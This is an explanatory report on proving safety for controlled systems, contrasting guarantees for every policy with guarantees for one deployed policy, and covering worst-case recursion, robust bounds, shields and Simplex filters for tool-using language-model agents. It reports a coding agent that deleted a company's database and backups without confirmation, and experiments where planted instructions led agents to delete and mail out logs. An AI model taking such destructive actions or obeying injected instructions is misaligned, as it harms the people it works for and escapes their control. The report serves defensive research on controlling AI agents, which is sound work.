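# Proving Safety for Every Possible Policy or Only for the Deployed One

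## Two kinds of safety claim about a controlled system

A controlled system consists of a policy (control engineers usually say controller), which is a rule for choosing actions, and an environment, which those actions change. Examples of such systems include a thermostat and the house it heats, an autopilot and an aircraft, and a language model and the file system it can edit. Safety claims about them put an upper bound on the probability of harm, and they come in two main kinds. An all-policies guarantee is a bound that holds for every policy in a stated class. A single-policy guarantee is a bound for one specified policy, in practice nearly always the trained one now in use.

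The difference is easy to miss because the published number can be the same. "Less than a one per cent chance of data loss" could be based on an analysis of what the tools permit or of one particular neural network. If the network is replaced, the figure still applies if it was based on the tools, but not if it was based on the old network.

### Policies, environments and the probability of harm

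A policy chooses the next action based on the observations so far. It can be a simple rule, such as "below 19 degrees, turn on the heating", or a neural network with billions of weights. It may depend only on the present situation or on the whole history, and it may be random, choosing one action 70% of the time and another 30%. A language-model agent, which is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads the results, also fits this definition. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) models such an agent as a policy over the available actions, given its history of interaction. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of how developers train these agents, also treats them as policies.

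The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates it with a robot on a grid of six squares. From one square, the robot may head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The policy chooses the direction, but the environment determines whether the robot moves.

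"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This restricts the environment, but the policy can still depend on the full history. For a language-model agent, the natural state would be the entire transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies, which grows without limit. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission and whether an irreversible call has already run.

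A Markov decision process alone does not determine how likely an event is, because it leaves the choice of action open. Adding a policy turns it into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone, in which every event has a definite probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that analyses such models, defines the probability of an event under a specific policy in this way. The risk of an environment therefore has no single value until somebody names the policy or says how to deal with not knowing it.

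Two more ingredients turn this into a safety question. The unsafe set, U, contains the states that count as harm, such as a collision or a wiped database. The time horizon, T, is the number of steps under consideration. Write π for a policy and s₀ for the starting state. The probability of harm is then

H(π, T) = the probability that the system, starting in s₀ and running π, enters U within T steps.

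This number describes a whole run. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can compound, so a policy that passes a robustness check at every step may still reach an unsafe state. H can only stay level or rise as the horizon T grows, so an upper bound on H for ten steps also holds for five, but may not hold for twenty.

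### A maintenance agent with three actions

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server, which is either intact or harmed. The server starts intact, and harm is permanent. The agent acts for 10 steps, and at each step it reads, makes a quick edit, or deletes. Reading is harmless. A quick edit changes the live system without the usual checks and causes harm with probability 0.05. Deleting always causes harm.

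The agent's trained policy, π₀, makes a quick edit with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise reads. These probabilities don't depend on the agent's earlier actions.

| Action | Probability of harm, if the server is intact | Probability that the trained policy picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 0 | 0.9 |
| Quick edit | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Delete | 1 | 0 |

The middle column describes the environment, and the right-hand column describes the policy. In the notation above, U contains only the state "harmed" and T is 10. The trained policy never deletes, but only because of its training. The delete command is still available, and a different policy with the same access could use it. The class of all policies for this server includes one that only reads, one that alternates reads and quick edits, one that deletes at the first opportunity, and one that reads nine times and then deletes.

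The model is tiny, but agents with a delete command do sometimes use it. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, causing an outage of more than 30 hours. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a problem during a routine task and chose deletion without asking anyone to confirm.

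### Three claims and how they relate

Let Π be a class of policies, and let the tolerance ε be the highest probability of harm that the people responsible will accept. A policy is safe if its probability of harm within T steps is at most ε. These definitions allow three safety claims.

- Every policy is safe: H(π, T) ≤ ε for all π in Π.
- This policy is safe: H(π₀, T) ≤ ε, where π₀ is the policy in use.
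- Some safe policy exists: H(π, T) ≤ ε for at least one π in Π.

Researchers use the word "verification" for more than one kind of safety claim. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the verification problem for a Markov decision process as checking that a requirement holds under all policies. They call the separate problem of finding one policy that meets the requirement strategy synthesis. Marzari and colleagues, who study neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, use "verification" for certifying a given policy after training and before deployment. To understand a claim that an agent has been "formally verified", a reader therefore needs to know which policies the proof covers.

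If every policy in Π is safe and π₀ belongs to Π, then π₀ is safe. If π₀ is in Π and is safe, then a safe policy exists in Π. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and a policy presses one of them once. The green button does nothing and the red one causes certain harm. If the deployed policy presses green, it is safe at any tolerance, but not every policy is safe, because another policy presses red. If the deployed policy presses red, a safe policy still exists, but the deployed one is certain to cause harm.

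The same relations show up as an ordering of numbers. For any π₀ in Π,

min H(π, T) ≤ H(π₀, T) ≤ max H(π, T),

where the minimum and maximum run over all policies in Π. To claim that every policy is safe is to claim that the maximum is within the tolerance. The existence claim needs only the minimum to be. Suppose that for some system the best policy causes harm with probability 0.001, the one in use with probability 0.02, and the worst with probability 0.6. At a tolerance of 0.05 the policy in use passes comfortably and the claim about every policy is false. Both findings are correct, and they do not conflict. In particular, an alarming worst case is no evidence that the deployed policy is dangerous. It shows that the environment leaves room for a dangerous one.

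Baheri and Wei demonstrated this gap in a file-system sandbox where an agent can read, change permissions, write, delete and send, and where certain sequences of calls do irreversible harm. They recorded 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never took any of those sequences. A certificate computed for that agent alone correctly put its risk at zero without forbidding any calls. With no calls forbidden, an adversarial controller using the same tools reached harm with probability 1.

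An all-policies guarantee is also limited, because it covers only the policies in the stated class Π. That class is partly a design choice. An engineer can shrink it by placing a shield between the policy and the environment. The shield lets only permitted actions through, and the engineer then claims safety only for policies whose executed actions all pass it. Removing policies from Π can lower the maximum over Π but never raise it, so a claim that is false when made about all conceivable policies may be true of those that remain.

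### Why the choice matters for AI

The distinction matters in practice for a language-model agent, because its policy often changes while its tools, permissions and file system stay the same. It matters little for a thermostat, which is not routinely retrained.

Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, is one way this happens. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, retrains its Composer model on its users' reactions. Each cycle takes about five hours and turns those reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and deploys it if it passes. If a proof about one version took a full day to compute, that version could be four releases out of date by the time the proof was ready, although Composer would still be reading files and running terminal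 commands as before.

Memory can also change the policy, even when the model's weights stay fixed. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) runs on a frozen language model. After a task, it writes what it has learned into an external library of skills, and before the next task it looks up a relevant one. Anthropic offers developers a similar tool, with which Claude checks a directory of its own notes before it starts work. Memory within a single run doesn't change the policy, since a policy may already use the whole history of the run. But notes from earlier runs do, because they can lead the agent to act differently in the same opening situation.

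The most drastic change is replacement, and the customer does not always choose it. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier carries a date in September 2025, on 30 November 2026, and requests to that model on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Even a flawless single-policy guarantee for an agent built on it would no longer apply to anything running on those platforms.

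How often a system causes harm can depend heavily on the model controlling it. Baheri and Wei tested seven controllers in their sandbox, six of them built on small open-weights language models. The controllers shared only the interface. Some runs included a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. With no filter in place, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from zero for the safest controller to 84.7% for the worst. Baheri and Wei conclude that any safety argument tied to a particular model is "obsolete almost as soon as written", and that a certificate should apply to the interface instead.

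*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the same idea about as far as it can go. It models the AI as a procedure with no content, which may return any action that the interface can express. It then proves that the surrounding software, a small agent framework called PocketFlow, blocks every forbidden effect whatever the procedure returns. Since the proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves, it still holds if the model is retrained. The method covers only effects that the software can recognise at the boundary, such as destructive file operations or unauthorised network traffic, and not whether the agent tells its user the truth.

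They also argue that no method that works on the model itself can give a guarantee this strong, because all such methods depend on learned behaviour. That is right, but it is a weaker objection to single-policy guarantees than it sounds, because learned behaviour is sometimes what makes a system acceptable. The maintenance agent's trained policy never deletes and seldom makes a quick edit, but an analysis that must allow for every possible policy cannot use that information. If some policy could misuse an action, the proof may succeed only if the agent is denied permission to take it, even under a policy that would have used it well.

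The operator of the maintenance agent can seek a proof that covers any model they might install, which may bring restrictions, or prove only the current model safe and start again after each change. Claims of intermediate breadth may also be possible, and these would still hold after some updates but not others. If the policy will change, which guarantee is worth the effort and restrictions it involves?

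## Computing the worst case over every policy

An all-policies guarantee requires an upper bound on max H(π, T), the largest probability of harm that any policy in the class can produce. Dynamic programming finds this maximum by working backward from the last step, without examining any policy individually. Testing policies one at a time cannot establish the bound, because a policy may mix its actions in any proportion, so even the maintenance agent has infinitely many policies.

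### The backward recursion

Let W_k(s) be the largest probability of entering the unsafe set U within the next k steps, starting from state s. Let A(s) be the actions that the class allows in s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Three rules determine every value:

- If s is in U, then W_k(s) = 1 for every k.
- If s is not in U and no steps remain, then W₀(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, W_k(s) = max over a in A(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) W_{k−1}(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

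The sum in the last rule is the probability of harm if the policy takes action a now and then behaves as badly as possible. Starting from W₀, the rule gives W₁ for every state, then W₂, and so on up to W_T(s₀), which is the worst case. Baheri and Wei use this recursion for their tool-using agents.

For the maintenance agent, the harmed state always has value 1. With one step left, the three actions available on an intact server have values 0, 0.05 and 1, so the maximum is 1 and the worst policy deletes. Extra steps cannot raise this maximum, so the worst case over ten steps is also 1.

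Now suppose the operator removes the delete command. Reading only uses up a step, so its value is W_{k−1}. A quick edit has value 0.05 + 0.95 W_{k−1}, which is at least as large.

| Steps left | Worst case if the agent reads now | Worst case if it makes a quick edit now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.401 |

The worst policy makes a quick edit at all ten steps. The server then survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, so the worst-case risk of losing it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. This bound holds for every policy that lacks the delete command, but few operators would tolerate a 40% risk.

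The recursion also accounts for harm that takes more than one step. Suppose the delete command is available again, but the agent must first take a step to grant itself permission to use it. With one step left, granting permission is harmless, and the worst choice is a quick edit, with value 0.05. With two steps left, granting permission has value 1 because a deletion can follow. Checking only each action's immediate effect would miss this.

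### Why memory and randomness cannot make it worse

The recursion picks one action for each state and number of remaining steps. A real policy may randomize and use the full history, so we need a proof that such a policy cannot do more harm than the one the recursion finds.

Let π be any policy in the class, and let h be a history (the record of all states and actions so far) ending in state s. Let w_k(h) be the probability that the system, running π after h, is in U now or enters it within k more steps. The claim is that w_k(h) ≤ W_k(s) for every history h and every k.

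With k = 0, both sides are 1 if s is in U and 0 if it is not. Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. If s is in U, both sides are again 1. If not, π picks each action a with some probability π(a | h), and the environment then moves to a next state, so

w_k(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) w_{k−1}(h, a, s′).

Since the claim holds for k − 1 steps, replacing w_{k−1}(h, a, s′) with W_{k−1}(s′) does not lower the right-hand side. Each inner sum is then at most W_k(s), which is by definition the largest of them. The outer sum is a weighted average of these inner sums, so it is also at most W_k(s). Therefore w_k(h) ≤ W_k(s), and the claim holds for every k.

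In the proof, a policy's randomness and memory affect only the weights in that average. The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that P(s′ | s, a) depends on the current state s and action a, not on the rest of the history h. A policy that always takes a maximising action reaches the bound, so W_T(s₀) equals max H(π, T). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the same argument to prove that history-dependent policies cannot collect more reward than the best state-based policy.

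The maximising policy may have to depend on how many steps remain, as the permission example shows. If the number of steps is unlimited, it only has to depend on the current state, according to *Adversaries*, a manual page for PRISM, a program that carries out such analyses.

### What the computation needs and what it costs

The worst-case calculation takes the transition probabilities, the unsafe set, the allowed actions and the horizon as inputs, but not the policy. An engineer can therefore compute the worst case without access to a model's weights, or before anyone has trained the model.

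This can also make the worst case much faster to compute than the risk of one neural network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ran both computations on a grid game in which an agent tries to avoid two moving obstacles. The model had 15,625 states. With no policy fixed, the analysis took 2 seconds and gave a collision probability of 1. With the trained policy, it took 1,325 seconds and gave 0.84. Nearly all of that time was spent building the model, which involves querying the network in each state it can reach. The worst-case figure is less informative, since an agent that can move freely can always steer into an obstacle.

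With S states and A actions, each round of the recursion takes on the order of S²A arithmetic operations, as Grand-Clément notes, and a horizon of T steps needs T rounds. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The time is polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. Each yes-or-no fact added to the description of a state can double the number of states, so 20 facts can produce about a million states and 40 about a trillion.

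Software can sometimes shrink the model by exploiting regularities. Volk and colleagues analyse a children's board game, Orchard, in which players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A compact diagram stores those transitions in 946 nodes, and merging states that behave alike removes 95% of the states.

With an unlimited horizon, value iteration repeats the recursion until the numbers settle. The numbers approach the true maximum from below, so stopping early understates the risk and can make an unsafe system appear safe. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular programs had no sound rule for when to stop until about a decade earlier. Newer methods also compute an upper bound.

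Linear programming avoids the problem. It finds the smallest non-negative numbers v(s) that equal 1 in U and satisfy v(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every other state and every allowed action. Any numbers that meet these conditions are an upper bound on the risk, even if they are not the smallest, so anyone can check them in one pass without trusting the program that found them. Linear programming takes polynomial time, whereas value iteration can need exponentially many rounds, but *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that value iteration is often faster on common benchmarks.

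### Asking a model checker

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that perform these computations on a model and a formally written requirement. The best known include PRISM and Storm. Their documentation uses "scheduler", "strategy" and "adversary" for what this report calls a policy. For the maintenance agent, the PRISM query would be

`Pmax=? [ F<=10 "harmed" ]`

where F means "eventually" and the bound limits it to ten steps. The result is the maximum over all schedulers, including any that use information hidden from the real agent. The user can also state a tolerance, as in `P<=0.05 [ F<=10 "harmed" ]`. PRISM's *The P operator* defines this requirement as true only if the bound holds for every policy. Storm handles an upper bound in the same way, by maximising: as Storm's *Properties* explains, if the largest probability is within the bound, so is the probability under any other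 way of making the choices. Writing Pmin in place of Pmax gives the risk of the safest policy, which for the maintenance agent is 0, since it could simply read ten times.

Both programs can also return a policy that attains the maximum, which gives engineers a concrete failure to study, such as an agent that makes ten quick edits in a row. This policy depends on which outcome is being maximized. In the game Orchard, Volk and colleagues find that the policy most likely to win collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, while a policy optimized for collecting them all does so with probability 0.91. For the same reason, if a system can cause several kinds of harm, engineers need to compute a separate maximum for each or define one unsafe set that includes them all.

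### When the transition probabilities are unknown

So far the probability that a quick edit causes harm has been exactly 0.05, but in practice somebody has to estimate it from logs. If the estimate is too low, the worst case computed from it will be too low as well.

The remedy is to replace each estimated distribution with a set of distributions that the data cannot rule out. For state s and action a, call this set C(s, a). The recursion then takes a second maximum:

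W̄_k(s) = max over a in A(s) of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) W̄_{k−1}(s′).

This is robust value iteration. If every set contains the true distribution, another induction shows that W̄_k(s) is at least W_k(s), so W̄_k(s) is an upper bound for every policy. If there is a 95% chance that every set built from the logs contains the true distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that the bound is valid for all policies at once.

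Baheri and Wei build each set by limiting how much probability may move from one outcome to another. When a single action has uncertain results, and only two outcomes are possible, their formula allows the probability of harm to exceed its estimate by

½ √((2/n) ln(2/δ)),

where n is the number of recorded uses and δ the chance of error. Take the maintenance agent without its delete command, and suppose that 5% of its logged quick edits caused harm. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 logged edits, the true rate could be as high as 0.093, and the ten-step worst case rises from 0.40 to 0.62. With 10,000 logged edits it is 0.48. If the logs contain no quick edits at all, the set includes certain harm and the bound is 1. An untested action therefore counts as dangerous whenever harm is among its possible outcomes.

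The inner maximum is easy to compute. The program sorts the possible next states by their current value and moves as much probability as the set permits towards the most dangerous ones. This also works when the data give a separate interval for each probability, which PRISM and Storm support.

The terms "robust" and "optimistic" can mislead anyone using these tools for safety. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe the usual "robust" problem as choosing a policy to maximise reward while the unknown probabilities take their least favourable values. They call the version that maximises over both policies and probabilities "optimistic". If the event is harm, however, maximising over both is the pessimistic calculation. The right PRISM query for this begins with `Pmaxmax`, where, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains, the first "max" refers to policies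 and the second to probabilities. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the Orchard die vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the highest chance of winning was 0.80 with favourable dice and 0.43 with unfavourable ones. Had winning been the harmful event, 0.43 would have badly understated the worst case.

Robust value iteration also treats the uncertainty about each action as independent of the rest, a property called rectangularity. Suppose harm requires two failures in a row, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and we know from the data only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The true maximum of p(1 − p) is 0.25. The recursion maximizes each probability separately, using 0.9 for both, and returns 0.81, a valid but loose upper bound. Accounting for the dependence between probabilities is hard. Suilen and colleagues list even evaluating one policy as NP-hard in general, so no efficient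 method is known. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in full generality, a step-by-step recursion works only when the uncertainty is independent at least from state to state.

### Continuous systems: some controller or every controller

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a program cannot list all its states. Engineers often model the unpredictable part of such a system, such as wind, as a disturbance with known limits but no probabilities, and require safety against the worst disturbance. Each starting state is then either safe or unsafe, and which one depends on whether the claim is that some controller keeps the system safe or that every controller does.

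Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3. Under full braking it stops after 10 metres, so if the wall is closer than that, no controller can prevent a crash. Under full acceleration it covers 87.5 metres in five seconds, so if the wall is further away than that, every controller is safe for those five seconds. At 50 metres, safety depends on the controller.

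The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe under any disturbance. At this speed, it contains the positions more than 10 metres from the wall. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) equates it with the largest safe set that a controller can keep the system from ever leaving.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing this set. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value of ℓ over the next t seconds when the controller tries to keep that value high and the disturbance pushes it down. Over a short time Δ, which takes the system from x to x′,

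V(x, t) ≈ min { ℓ(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(x′, t − Δ) }.

This is again a backward recursion, and it becomes a partial differential equation as Δ shrinks. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) equates the viability kernel with the set of states where V is at least zero. Replacing the maximum over controls with a minimum gives the states where every controller is safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, gives the general rule that "some control" and "all controls" require opposite optimisations.

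The states outside the viability kernel make up the backward reachable tube of the unsafe set. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the tube contains the states from which no controller can avoid failure under the worst disturbance. But *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the same term for the states from which one particular policy fails. At 50 metres from the wall, the car is outside the first tube, but inside the second if the policy is to keep accelerating.

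Solving the equation on a grid becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 grid points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to approximate the value function, then verify the safe region it describes under one fixed backup policy. One policy is enough to show that a state belongs to the viability kernel, because membership requires only that some controller can keep the system safe from that state. This verification does not show that other controllers are safe there.

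Without a time limit, no position in front of the wall is safe under every controller, because a car that keeps accelerating eventually hits the wall. A guarantee that covers every policy for this car must therefore rule out some uses of the accelerator. The viability kernel contains the states in which a safe choice would remain.

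## Restricting actions so that every remaining policy is safe

The car heading for a wall crashes under some controllers, but one rule makes it safe under every controller that obeys it. Suppose the controller chooses once a second between full braking and full acceleration. At 10 metres per second, a second of acceleration carries the car 11.5 metres and raises its speed to 13, and it then needs 16.9 metres to stop. It can afford to accelerate only if the wall is more than 28.4 metres away. For speed v and distance d, the rule is

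accelerate only if d > v + 1.5 + (v + 3)²/10.

The rule always allows braking. It is a control envelope, which means it gives the set of safe actions in each state and lets the policy choose among them. A policy is admissible if it executes only actions the rule permits. Under this rule, a cautious driver and a neural network with random weights are equally safe, provided something stops the network from executing forbidden actions.

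The proof is by induction. The car starts in the viability kernel, where it can still stop in time. Every permitted action leads to another state in the kernel, so the car never leaves it. Restricting the actions therefore makes every admissible policy safe, with no time limit, whereas the kernel alone guarantees only that some safe policy exists.

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, follow the same order to build a steering filter for cars. They first prove that a safe steering angle exists in every state of a chosen region. They then construct a small neural network that passes safe angles through and replaces unsafe ones, whichever controller proposed them. In a driving simulator, the filter cut collisions with obstacles by 99.4% to 100%. The proof covers a simplified bicycle model of the car, which the simulated vehicle only approximates.

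### Shield synthesis step by step

An engineer can write the rule by hand for a car and a wall, but for larger systems a program derives it from a model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method as a game against an environment that always produces the worst possible outcome.

To see how it works, divide the road into cells and let the car's speed be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the policy changes the speed by at most one, and the car then moves that many cells. The program proceeds as follows:

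1. It marks every unsafe state as dangerous. Here these are the states in which the car has reached the wall.
2. It adds every state in which each available action could lead to a dangerous state. This adds speed 2 with one cell left, and speed 3 with one or two cells left, because the car hits the wall even if it brakes.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes. The second round adds speed 3 with three cells left, since braking leads to speed 2 with one cell left. The third round adds nothing.
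4. In each remaining state, it permits exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in remaining states.

At speed 2 with five cells left, the resulting shield lets the car brake or hold its speed but blocks acceleration. Accelerating would take the car to speed 3 with two cells left, and it would crash one step later.

The car in this example always moves as commanded, whereas Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone in a gusty wind, where each action has several possible outcomes. A cell next to a building is dangerous if the wind could blow the drone into the building whichever way it tries to fly. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. If the starting state is dangerous, no shield exists, and the engineers have to relax the requirement or change the system.

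A shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses (pre-shielding) or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe (post-shielding). *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pre-shielding software that computes the risk of every state-action pair and masks the unsafe actions at each step of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) pointed out that neither approach requires access to the policy's inner workings. The worst-case calculation doesn't require it either.

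### The maximally permissive shield

A shield that permits only braking is safe, but it keeps the car from going anywhere, so engineers want the safe shield that permits as many actions as possible. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines a maximally permissive safety controller as one that permits, in every state, every action that any other safety controller permits. When harm must never happen and some safe controller exists, exactly one safety controller is maximally permissive.

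The reason is that any two safe shields can be merged into one that permits whatever either one permits. Each permitted action leads to a state that at least one of the two covers, so the merged shield is also safe. Merging all the safe shields therefore gives the largest one, which the four steps above produce.

This shield blocks an action only if the environment could then make harm unavoidable. It allows every policy that is safe whatever the environment does. It also excludes some policies that would have avoided harm by luck, such as one that flies a drone close to a building on a day when the wind happens to drop.

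This result is weaker for continuous systems. Corsi and colleagues divide the state space into a grid and assume the worst case wherever they are uncertain, so their shield is maximally permissive for the grid but not necessarily for the real system. A finer grid permits more actions but takes longer to compute. For control envelopes, which engineers usually write as formulas over continuous quantities, *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) proves that a most permissive solution exists. *CESAR* (2023) presents an algorithm that takes an engineer's formula with blanks and fills them with the most permissive conditions it can prove safe.

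Corsi and colleagues also show how to combine shields when a robot discovers new obstacles. The combined shield permits only the actions that both shields permit, which can leave some states with no permitted action. The program has to remove these states, then any states that lead unavoidably to them, and so on. In their tests, combining shields was up to five times faster than computing a new one.

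### Simplex and the backup controller

The Simplex architecture needs only one backup controller that engineers have proved safe from a known set of states, rather than a full search of the model. An unverified controller runs the system until its next action would take the system outside that set, and then the backup takes over.

Clement and colleagues give the proof for their racing car, whose backup policy they verified in advance. The filter executes a proposed action only if the next state lies in the certified region. Otherwise it executes the backup's action, which also keeps the car in the region. A car that starts in the region therefore stays there, so the guarantee about the backup extends to every policy that runs behind the filter.

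In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the unfiltered controller crashed every time and the backup alone crashed four times. With the filter there were no crashes, although it overrode 58% of the actions on average. The proof does not fully explain this result, because the simulation included sensing errors and disturbances that the verified model left out, and the filter also braked whenever it predicted that the car would leave the certified region.

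Engineers developed Simplex to let them replace controllers while a system is running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, which led to what they call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and upgrading a majority brings the system down if the new version has a bug.

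Simplex runs the new controller alongside the old one on live data, but switches to it only once its output has settled. A separate safety controller can monitor the new one and keep it in a safe state. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on a computer balancing an upside-down pendulum. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it was running and insert any bugs they liked, and report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

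Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, treat "shield" and "Simplex" as two names for one framework. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two differ in practice, because Simplex imposes the backup's action while a shield lets the policy choose any safe one. Simplex also becomes more restrictive when its backup is less capable. If the backup brakes weakly, the filter has to intervene far from the wall, even if a better driver could still have stopped.

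### When some risk is unavoidable

Many systems cannot rule out harm entirely, and for these the argument for a unique largest shield fails. For example, if the maintenance agent has no delete command and the tolerance is 0.05, a shield that permits a quick edit only at the first step is safe, with a risk of exactly 0.05. So is a shield that permits one only at the second step. Merging the two shields permits two quick edits, which raises the risk to 0.0975, above the tolerance.

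A common kind of probabilistic shield has a threshold that does not limit the risk of the whole run. The shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk from that point on within the threshold by behaving as safely as possible afterward. One quick edit followed by nine reads has a risk of 0.05, so the shield permits the edit. It permits another at the next step for the same reason, and an agent that makes ten quick edits this way has a total risk of 0.40. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this defect but accept it because the alternative they consider, which counts risks already taken, tends to be conservative and hard to compute. An operator told that an agent has a "5% shield" should ask whether the 5% applies to each decision or to the whole run.

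Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by keeping a running budget. Let y be the risk the agent may still take, starting at the tolerance. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, and the average over the outcomes may not exceed y. For a quick edit with y = 0.05, the harmed state must receive 1, so the budget y′ of the intact state has to satisfy

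0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × y′ ≤ 0.05.

The only solution is y′ = 0, and the agent can only read for the rest of the run. If it chooses a quick edit with probability 0.1 and otherwise reads, the step uses up only about 0.005. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits every safe policy and no others. However, the shield restricts the agent's action probabilities, so it requires them as input. A language-model agent that returns only a finished tool call does not supply them.

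A simpler remedy is to forbid actions state by state until the worst case over the whole run is within the tolerance. For the maintenance agent, this means forbidding quick edits altogether, since "intact" is the only state in which it can still act. In a model with more such states, the restrictions can be much more selective.

### A shield built from an agent's logs

Baheri and Wei take this last approach with tool-using agents, for which nobody has a model of the environment in advance. They build one from records of past runs.

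The first task is to choose the predicates, the yes-or-no facts that replace the transcript. The file-system sandbox has four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether a destructive call has already happened. These give 16 possible states. The agent has six actions: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. There are therefore 96 state-action pairs. The shield must always permit halting, which hands control to a human and ends the run safely.

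In the abstraction, the next state may depend only on the current facts and the action. So if deleting is dangerous only in certain folders, the action or the facts must include the folder. The environment must also respond the same way whichever model made the call, and the engineers must list every possible outcome of each call, though they don't need to give its probability.

The logs then supply the probabilities, with a complication. What happens early in a run affects what the agent tries later, so the number of times it tries an action is itself entangled with the results. Baheri and Wei deal with this by fixing a quota n₀ for each pair before anyone looks at the data, and using exactly the first n₀ outcomes. If a pair falls short of its quota, they allow any probabilities at all over its possible outcomes. Otherwise the confidence set contains every distribution whose total absolute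 difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √((2/n₀) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of possible outcomes, R the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. Since R appears inside a logarithm, covering many pairs at once costs little. With 4,000 observations per pair, two possible outcomes each and δ = 0.05, the largest probability that can shift towards harm is 0.021 for one pair and 0.032 if 96 pairs must hold together.

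Robust value iteration over these sets, restricted to the permitted actions, gives the bound W̄_T(s₀). The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs,

H(π, T) ≤ W̄_T(s₀) for every admissible policy π.

The chance of error comes from the logs, not the policy, so installing ten successive models behind the shield does not increase that chance. For the same reason, the bound holds for every possible shield at once, so engineers can use the same logs to choose a shield and to certify it.

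### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that permits only halting always meets the tolerance, so a certifiable shield exists for every system that starts in a safe state. Finding the least restrictive one is a hard combinatorial problem, and Baheri and Wei use a greedy method that is not guaranteed to find it.

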